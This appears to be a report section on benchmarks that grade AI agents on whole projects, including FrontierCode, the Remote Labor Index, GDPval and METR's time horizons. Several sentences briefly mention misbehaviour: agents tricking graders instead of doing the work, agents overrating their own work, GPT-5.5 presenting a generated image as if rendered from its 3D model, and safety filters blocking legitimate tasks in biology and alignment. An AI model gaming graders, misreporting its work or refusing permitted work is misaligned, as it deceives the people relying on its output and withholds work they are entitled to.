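Some newer benchmarks try to grade patches by maintainers' standards. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They also listed what a patch must do before they would merge it. A patch that misses any of these requirements, called blockers, scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted rubric score that also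 counts less important qualities such as readability.

Several of the checks address faults that ordinary tests miss. The grader checks an agent's own tests by running them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. Another check limits which files a patch may change. A language model adapts the tests when a patch uses different names, to avoid the pylint problem. Lu and colleagues report 81 percent fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but they say in one place that the figure covers only bad patches that pass and in another that it covers all errors.

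One task asks for a new function that prints warnings with "warning:" in front. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. Some maintainers would surely have let it through, and the choice of blockers can greatly change a model's score.

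The second version, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43 percent more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on this version and version 1.1.

| Model | Score on 1.1 (percent) | Score on 2.0 (percent) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
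| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

The two leaders lost 9 to 11 points on the harder version, while the others lost 19 to 27. On version 1.1, all eight models had scored within 11 points of each other, which hid how far apart they were on harder work. The ranking stayed similar, except that SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, so the company at least did not design the new version to favor it.

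Other coding benchmarks can be a poor guide to these scores. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat an older Cognition model, SWE-1.7, by 31 points on the DeepSWE benchmark but by only 2 points on FrontierCode 1.1. This may be partly because Cognition trained SWE-1.7 with its own standards of good code in mind.

Maintainers would probably reject fewer than 54.5 percent of Opus 5.5's patches, even though it scored 45.5 percent. Patches that clear every blocker still lose points for lesser faults, so the share that clear them must be at least 45.5 percent. *Introducing FrontierCode* gives no score for human developers. METR's maintainers turned down nearly a third of patches that their own projects had merged, so a skilled person who had not seen the list of blockers might also fall well short of 100 percent.

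FrontierCode 2.0 deliberately leaves some requirements unstated. For example, if the instructions mention a fault in one part of the code and a similar part has the same fault, the agent should fix both. OpenAI's reviewers counted some unstated requirements in SWE-bench Verified as flaws. The difference is that a competent developer could work out the need to fix a duplicated fault from the instructions and the surrounding code, but not the name "get_annotation". Outsiders cannot easily check whether FrontierCode's unstated requirements can be worked out this way, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 "Not enough info".

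The best models are improving quickly by this stricter standard. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest tasks of the first version. By October, Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 percent on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.1, though the two versions are not strictly comparable. Stronger models have come out since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists cleaner code style among the models' advances. METR's maintainers had marked GPT-5 down for its code style, among other things.

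## Whole projects judged against professional work

Many clients buy something larger than a patch to an existing program, such as an advertisement or a set of architectural drawings, and researchers can give AI agents the same commissions. The agent gets the brief and files that a professional worked from, and people compare its work with the professional's. This tests most of the steps from reading the brief to handing over the finished files.

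### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes its 240 projects, which cover 23 kinds of freelance work, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers examples of work they had already done. Each project has a brief, input files and the professional's finished deliverable. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one project, in which a freelancer used photographs of a set of earbuds to make a 3D model and five animations of their features. The freelancer reported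 spending 60 hours on it.

Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues define the automation rate as the share of projects that pass, so an almost finished project counts as a failure.

Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Two people who each accepted a random 3 percent of deliverables would agree about 94 percent of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable that the evaluators accepted, so wrong acceptances are probably rare, but wrong rejections are harder to rule out.

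RLI compares the agent's work with the professional's own deliverable, so the automation rate does not show how often a second professional would pass. Freelancers chose which old work to sell and may have picked their better pieces. A freelancer can usually send the client a draft and ask what to change, but the agent has only the brief. RLI also leaves out projects that depend on talking to the client or working in a team, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could do a freelancer's whole job.

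### Rubric scores and full-pass rates

Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. So they asked evaluators for an overall verdict instead.

A rubric score can mislead even if the rubric lists everything the client wants. Suppose each project has twenty criteria, the client needs all of them, and a system meets each one 90 percent of the time. Its average rubric score is 90 percent. If failures on different criteria are independent, the share of projects that meet every criterion is

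0.9^20 ≈ 0.12.

Now suppose that failures are strongly correlated because they usually come from misunderstanding the brief. The system understands 85 percent of briefs and then meets each criterion 99 percent of the time. It misunderstands the other 15 percent and then meets each criterion only 39 percent of the time. The average rubric score is still 90 percent, but the full-pass rate is

0.85 × 0.99^20 + 0.15 × 0.39^20 ≈ 0.70.

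The correlation between any two criteria in this example is about 0.5. More extreme patterns give an even wider range:

| How the failures fall | Rubric score | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every project misses exactly two criteria | 90% | 0% |
| Failures are independent | 90% | 12% |
| Most failures are in misunderstood projects | 90% | 70% |
| One project in ten misses every criterion | 90% | 90% |

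The two measures can also improve at different times. If failures are independent, raising the rubric score from 65 to 80 percent increases the full-pass rate only from about 0.02 percent to 1 percent, while raising it from 90 to 97 percent increases the full-pass rate from 12 to 54 percent. A company that counts only finished projects might therefore see almost no progress for years, followed by a sudden large improvement.

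On a sales benchmark from the company Rox, most leading models averaged 85 to 91 percent, but the best fully completed only about 30 percent of the 36 tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). If each task had nine or ten independent criteria, a model that met each one 88 percent of the time would fully complete about the same share of tasks. Ten of the 49 models never completed a task.

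The full-pass rate also depends on how good the work has to be. Fortune (2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which AI models reached a score of 7, or "minimally sufficient", on about 65 percent of tasks in late 2025. When the standard was a 9, or "superior", their chance of success never exceeded 50 percent.

### Why the first agents failed

When RLI came out, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six projects out of 240. The other five agents completed between two and five projects each, so their ranking could easily be due to chance.

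To detect smaller differences, Mazeika and colleagues also asked evaluators which of two AI deliverables was closer to acceptable. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Manus was 98 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest-rated agent, which implies odds of about 1.8 to 1. Newer models generally did better on this measure, even though nearly all their work was unacceptable.

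Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the evaluators' reasons for rejecting work into four categories.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Files that were empty or would not open |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looked different in each view |

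Only the inconsistencies are clearly composition failures, since each picture of the house might look fine until a client compares it with the others. A test of drawing alone would reveal childish drawings, and a test of video production would probably reveal an 8-second limit. RLI's low scores at launch are therefore stronger evidence that agents lacked abilities or suitable tools than that they did each part well but combined the parts badly.

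However, the breakdown may understate composition failures. The categories could overlap, but the percentages add up to only 114, so few deliverables had more than one recorded problem. An evaluator who opened an empty file had little reason to look for subtler problems.

The successes included separating vocals from music, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. Much of the work in these projects was in text or in a single image or sound file.

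### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 of 240 projects, compared with 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Allowing only for chance, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 21 percent. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the five-project difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

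Better tools could explain some of the improvement since launch. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The July agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 applications for work such as 3D modelling and video editing. These agents could also see the screen, click and type.

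The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tended to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the money runs out. The center found that the critic improved results, but did not say by how much.

Better tools are unlikely to explain most of the rise. Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even after the researchers extended the time limit and installed more software. Fable 5 then scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same basic set-up. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, but the center raised the limit because the model costs more to run, and it chose both limits so that most projects would finish within them. Running a 2025 model with the 2026 tools and critic would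 make it clearer how much they contributed.

The median project cost $200 when a person did it, so an agent that spent its full $150 budget on that project would save the client only $50, minus the cost of checking its work.

The center also shows three of Fable 5's deliverables, none of which a client would have accepted. One project was to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

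Another brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Someone who looked only at the picture would have given it a good score, but a client who tried to view the room from another angle or move the bath would have found that the picture and the model did not match.

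Current models may well do better. The center says using professional software is among agents' weakest skills, and agents have since improved at operating computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't easily check RLI's results because the researchers keep 230 of the 240 projects private to stop models from learning the answers. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

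### An automated judge that accepted too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to open both the agent's and the professional's deliverables and decide whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center set the judge's threshold using four earlier agents, whose work human evaluators had accepted 3.3 percent of the time overall. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

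| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agents, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across only a handful of models, but it overstated acceptance by a factor of 2.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Opus 4.8. Even if it passed every project that people accepted, people accepted at most 35 percent of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed. A company that used the judge to decide what to send to clients would mostly send work that the clients would reject.

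According to the center, this happens because judging a deliverable requires the same skills as producing it. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to discover that GPT-5.5 had not made the bathroom picture from it. An AI judge that cannot use the software well will miss the problem.

The critic may have made the error worse. An agent that revises its work until an AI critic finds no more faults will tend to fix those that AI can detect and leave the others, so another AI judge might approve the result too easily. If the four earlier agents worked without a critic, the threshold that suited them would be too lenient for the new ones. To test this, the researchers could run the judge on work that the same model produced with and without the critic.

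OpenAI found that the automated grader for its GDPval benchmark agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

### Trying to automate the work of a research group

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and experiment design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

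*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score in October 2026, at 65 percent of rubric items. A score of 100 percent on a task would mean that Epoch could safely hand that task to the AI. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

The models may have met mostly the easier criteria, so a 65 percent score does not mean that 65 percent of the work is done. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments, and GPT-6 Astra mistook a fault in its own experiment for a finding. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow, but its chart was too crowded to communicate its point, while the one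 Epoch's designer made was simple.

With only 11 tasks, it's not surprising that nothing passed. If each task had ten independent criteria and a model met each one 65 percent of the time, it would meet all ten on about 1.3 percent of tasks. The result is still useful for judging the level of performance, because Epoch applied the standard it uses for its employees.

Epoch had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try. Staff now use AI for part of that step in their daily work. Removing the task makes the benchmark a poor measure of progress over time. If researchers drop each task once models can do it, the full-pass rate on the remaining tasks will stay near zero until AI can do everything. To track automation fairly, Epoch would have to count the charting task as a success.

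*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met the employee standard.

Epoch has also tested whether AI agents can carry out a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the human researchers' improvement. The test covers only one paper, and the comparison is demanding because most research projects produce worse results than a published success.

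### Projects spread over thousands of files

RLI gives an agent only the files it needs, but office workers often have to find the relevant information first. AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 91 tasks based on projects lasting several weeks. The information for these tasks is scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files.

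Fable 5 had the highest rubric score when the benchmark came out, but it met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3 percent). On 31 of the tasks, no model scored above 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. A careful professional might also miss a criterion, so the 3 percent figure is a better measure of how often the work was complete than of how far the model was behind people.

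The kinds of mistakes changed as models improved. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources. Suppose an email changes a project's budget, and a later meeting transcript shows that the change applies to only one department. A model might summarise both documents correctly, and so pass a test of summarising, but still put the wrong total in its report.

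This change suggests that composition failures make up a larger share of the remaining failures as models get better at the parts. It can also make the work harder to check, because a reviewer can easily see that a file is empty but may have to read most of the same documents as the model to notice the wrong budget.

Some newer tests show much higher success rates. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays with changing responsibilities and organisational rules that agents have to follow. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent. A simulated day is easier to control than a real one, but the result is evidence against the idea that today's best models nearly always fail at long, multi-part assignments.

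### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 mostly digital occupations. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each, and the average task takes a professional about seven hours. One task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, is to write a report for a police chief about buying new rifles. Experts in the occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's.

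Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60 percent of comparisons and called 14 percent a tie, which leaves 26 percent in which they preferred the professional's work. By this measure, the model was superhuman. The standard version of GPT-5.2 won or tied 71 percent of the time but completed only 2.5 percent of RLI projects.

The benchmarks differ in many ways besides the difficulty of combining steps, so that difficulty can't be assumed to explain the whole difference in results. Brand and Burnham compare them with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law.

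| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers | Designs, video, audio and 3D models |
| Files supplied | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant files | Only what is needed |
| Who grades the work | People, by comparison | An AI model, by rubric | People, by comparison |
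| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length alone cannot explain the scores. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a much lower top score than GDPval, and RLI's success rate does not fall as projects get longer. The irrelevant files may make APEX-Agents harder, but its tasks were also revised specifically to challenge AI models. GDPval and RLI differ most obviously in the output they require. Models have long been worse with video and 3D objects than with text, and that weakness probably explains much of the gap in scores.

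Some GDPval tasks have also become easier with time. About 5 percent are set in the past, including one that asks for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can now look up what happened.

GDPval may still overstate how much of a job a model can do, because each task comes with complete instructions and all the necessary information. An account manager who prepares a quote may first have to find out what the customer wants and which prices are out of date. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores on all three benchmarks to mean more useful AI, but mostly for tasks that people have already defined. Workers would then spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

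Artificial Analysis now uses AA-Briefcase in its main index and lists its own version of GDPval separately, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. This probably helps the index distinguish between the leading models, since scores on GDPval were already much closer to the maximum.

### Whether rankings carry over to whole projects

These benchmarks clearly show that a high score on one kind of work doesn't imply a high score on another. One can check whether models still rank in the same order by comparing these results with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. However, few models have published scores on both the index and the same set of whole tasks.

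Some of the newest comparisons come from GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from the research company SemiAnalysis that covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4 percent for Fable 5.2 and 12 percent for Opus 5.5.

| Models compared | ECI scores | Scores on whole tasks |
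|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 161 and 159 | RLI: 15.8% and 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 | 169 and 166 | Epoch's tasks: about 65% each |
| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 174 and 169 | GDPx: 16.4% and 12% |

The index figures in the first row come from LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. The 159 is GPT-5.5 Pro's score, but the standard GPT-5.5 attempted the RLI projects, so that comparison is approximate. The October scores for GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are from Mantell and Stewart, and the record of 174 for Fable 5.2 is from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

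None of these pairs reverses its order, although one is a tie. GPT-6.2 Astra also fits the pattern, because it shares the top of the index with Fable 5.2 and did better than Opus 5.5 on GDPx. But the comparison covers only seven models, and no more than three attempted the same set of tasks. Part of the agreement may reflect release dates, as it did among Zhu's benchmarks. These results give some reason to expect rankings to carry over, but the sample is far too small for a useful correlation.

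The index is a poor guide to how much two models differ. Of two models about two points apart on the index, one had more than twice as many accepted projects on RLI as the other, while two models three points apart tied on Epoch's tasks. Gemini 4 Argon was only three points behind GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on the index, but 16 to 19 points behind them on FrontierCode 2.0, the benchmark of code that maintainers would accept.

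The scoring rules can also change a ranking. Safety filters sometimes stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting GDPx tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that excludes those fields. It also gives partial credit in law and finance. Refusals should count as failures for a company that wants help with biology, because it still has to find someone else to do the work, but not for a forecaster who wants to know what the models can do.

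For a particular job, scores on related work may be a better guide than an overall index. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks alone, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

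## Measuring agents by the length of the tasks they complete

A manager can't easily work out which tasks to give an AI agent from a benchmark score of 65 percent. METR makes its results easier to interpret by reporting an agent's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the agent completes with a 50 percent success rate.

METR's longer tasks test much more than single steps, because the agent has to plan the work, carry it out and deal with its own earlier mistakes. A typical example is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. But these tasks cover only part of most jobs, since somebody has already specified the work and written a program to grade it.

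### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single slow person has less effect than in an ordinary average.)

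METR then has each agent attempt each task six times. A program grades the attempts, and reviewers look for cases where the agent tricked the grader instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t).

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two makes as much difference as going from four hours to eight.

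Suppose an agent has a time horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, roughly the average for METR's original tasks according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

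The 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 80 percent success, in this case about 24 minutes. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks therefore succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long.

### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simpler curve, as METR notes. It is the chain model with minutes in place of steps, so success falls exponentially with length. If an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, its chance of success is

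S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Success falls to 50 percent on tasks of length h, 25 percent on tasks twice as long and 12.5 percent on tasks three times as long. To find the 80 percent horizon, set S(t) to 0.8:

t = h × log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.32h.

So the model predicts that every agent's 80 percent horizon will be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 as of GPT-5's release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 date from February 2026.

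| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon predicted by constant risk (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 | 20 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 25 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 870 | 63 | 280 |

All three models fall short of the prediction, with ratios of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.07. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so the figures for Opus 4.6 may have changed since.

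The slopes of METR's curves also conflict with a constant risk. If the risk were constant, the odds of failure on a task of length t would be 2^(t/h) − 1. On a task twice as long, they would be

2^(2t/h) − 1 = (2^(t/h) − 1) × (2^(t/h) + 1),

which is always more than twice as high. On METR's original tasks, doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by only about 1.8 on average (e^0.6). Part of the difference may come from errors in the human times, which flatten the curve.

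A more important reason is probably that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the risk is constant within each task, but only half the tasks suit the agent. Its chance of success halves with every 15 hours of task length on those, and with every 30 minutes on the rest. Across all the tasks, the agent's 50 percent horizon is about 109 minutes and its 80 percent horizon is about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. That is close to the ratios for o3 and GPT-5, even though Ord's model is exactly right for each half of the tasks.

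Repeated attempts show that tasks of similar length differ in how reliably a model completes them. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found similar consistency across 26 AI models. When a model repeated a task, its results were unanimous 83 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if attempts were independent and the fitted curve were right.

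This consistency limits how much a user can gain by rerunning the agent. GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks, so retries could not raise its success rate much above two-thirds.

It also helps to explain why agents fail. If random slips built up over a long task, an agent would fail some attempts and succeed at others. An agent that fails a task every time has probably met a particular obstacle, such as a skill it lacks, an unclear instruction or a flawed grader. A handover between subtasks that goes wrong in the same way every time would also cause consistent failure, so these results do not rule out composition failures. They are, however, evidence against the idea that agents fail long tasks mainly because of a random slip at one of many steps.

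*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles. It treats the resulting curve as a convenient summary, not a description of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

### The November 2026 update

In METR's latest results, time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, which is roughly consistent with the reported rate, given that the tasks have changed.

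Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. These superhuman results on fairly large pieces of work are strong evidence that AI agents can do more than short, isolated steps.

The results were weaker on work that requires judgement and gets no quick feedback. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

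Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is hard to reconcile with the claim that no design was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to use. Either way, the models are getting better at this work too.

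Designing an evaluation is one job where doing each part well may not produce a useful result. A model could write clear instructions, realistic problems and a working grader, but still produce a test of something METR already knows how to measure. No automatic check of the separate parts would find that fault.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar divide. Agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding existing software or looking for security flaws. They were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

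How developers train models may explain much of this pattern. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. A program that can grade a benchmark can also supply the reward, so models get the most practice at work that is easiest to test. Time horizons may therefore grow faster than agents' ability to do work whose quality takes months to become clear.

### How precise the figures are

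METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exactly known, but the times are often rough. Nguyen and Fithian report that each task typically has about four human attempts, and that METR uses an expert's estimate for 29 percent of tasks because it lacks enough valid results. The times are least reliable for long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the second version of the test, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those.

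*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under several assumptions about how wrong the human times might be. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under each assumption, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by about the typical difference between two people's times, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

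It makes sense that the doubling time is more reliable. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks, the longest tasks would look too short, and METR would underestimate both the newest models' horizons and the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

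If a reported horizon of 27 hours were off by a factor of 2.3, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. That range matters to someone deciding whether to give an agent a two-day task. The error matters much less to a forecaster, because 2.3 is only about 1.2 doublings. At the current rate, that would move the date at which agents reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

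METR bases a task's length only on the people who finish it. If two people finish a task in an hour and two others give up, METR counts it as a one-hour task, though it is clearly harder than a task that all four finish in an hour. Accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent in ErnestScribbler's analysis. However, the people METR hires don't know the software they are working on, so they probably take longer than experts who do the same work every day, which would make the horizons too long.

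The choice of tasks affects both the horizons and the trend. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler's reassuring result therefore applies to errors in the human times, not to a different choice of software tasks.

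Even with the larger set, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of 320 minutes had a 95 percent confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. GPT-5's interval, 117 to 480 minutes, overlaps most of that range. Claude Opus 4.5 plausibly ranks above GPT-5, but their horizons alone are weak evidence for that order.

### Where extra length adds little difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount, which need not be true. Nguyen and Fithian instead inferred the relationship from the data. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for the AI models and compared this with how long the task took people.

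The tasks in this set got steadily harder for AI models as the logarithm of human completion time increased over most of the range, but hardly any harder between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a simple version of METR's formula did. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the methods gave almost the same success curves, so the flat stretch doesn't justify dismissing the latest horizons.

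Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's straight line seems to have smoothed over the flat stretch. The published figures may therefore track ability very well even where they are inaccurate as times.

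This affects what exponential progress means. An ability score that rises by the same amount every month becomes an exponential curve when METR converts it into hours. Hours are easy to understand, but the conversion depends on how difficulty changes with task length. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether this relationship holds beyond about a day of work. Horizons could jump from days to weeks with little gain in ability if difficulty again rose more slowly with length, or stall while models kept improving if it rose faster.

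Longer tasks would help answer that, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR considers measurements above 16 hours with the 228-task set unreliable, which is one reason it needed new tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

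### What a time horizon does not mean

According to METR, a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time an agent spends on it. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR does not count a long list of short tasks as a long task. It treats a thousand separate hour-long maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. This rule helps make the measure relevant to whole jobs, because when a task can't easily be split, later work depends on earlier work and an agent has to cope with what it has already done.

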